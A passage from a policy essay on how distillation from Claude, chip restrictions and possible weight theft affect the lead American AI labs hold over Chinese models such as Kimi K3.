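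The public evidence that copying happened is stronger than the evidence of how much it helped. A model that calls itself Claude has probably learned from Claude's answers, but some of those could have come from ordinary web pages, and we can't tell from the name which skills the model learned from them. K3's results in hacking may be more informative. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is weak at hacking. That would make sense if the safeguards on public American models had kept Moonshot from collecting many examples of working attacks. A better test would compare K3 with American models on two sets of equally difficult tasks, one that American models answer freely and one that they refuse. If K3 lagged much further behind on the second set, copying would probably explain much of its other results.

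The crackdown on distillation by American companies and officials will be an imperfect further test, because Washington also restricted remote access to chips in November 2026. If Chinese models fall further behind in the coming months, it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible.

Theft could shorten the lead much more. A spy who copied a model's weights would give China the finished model, including any abilities that the public version refuses to use, and China wouldn't have to pay to train it. Parrack therefore thinks the American lead is unreliable while companies' security is weak. China would still need chips to run the stolen model, though, so the United States could run far more copies.
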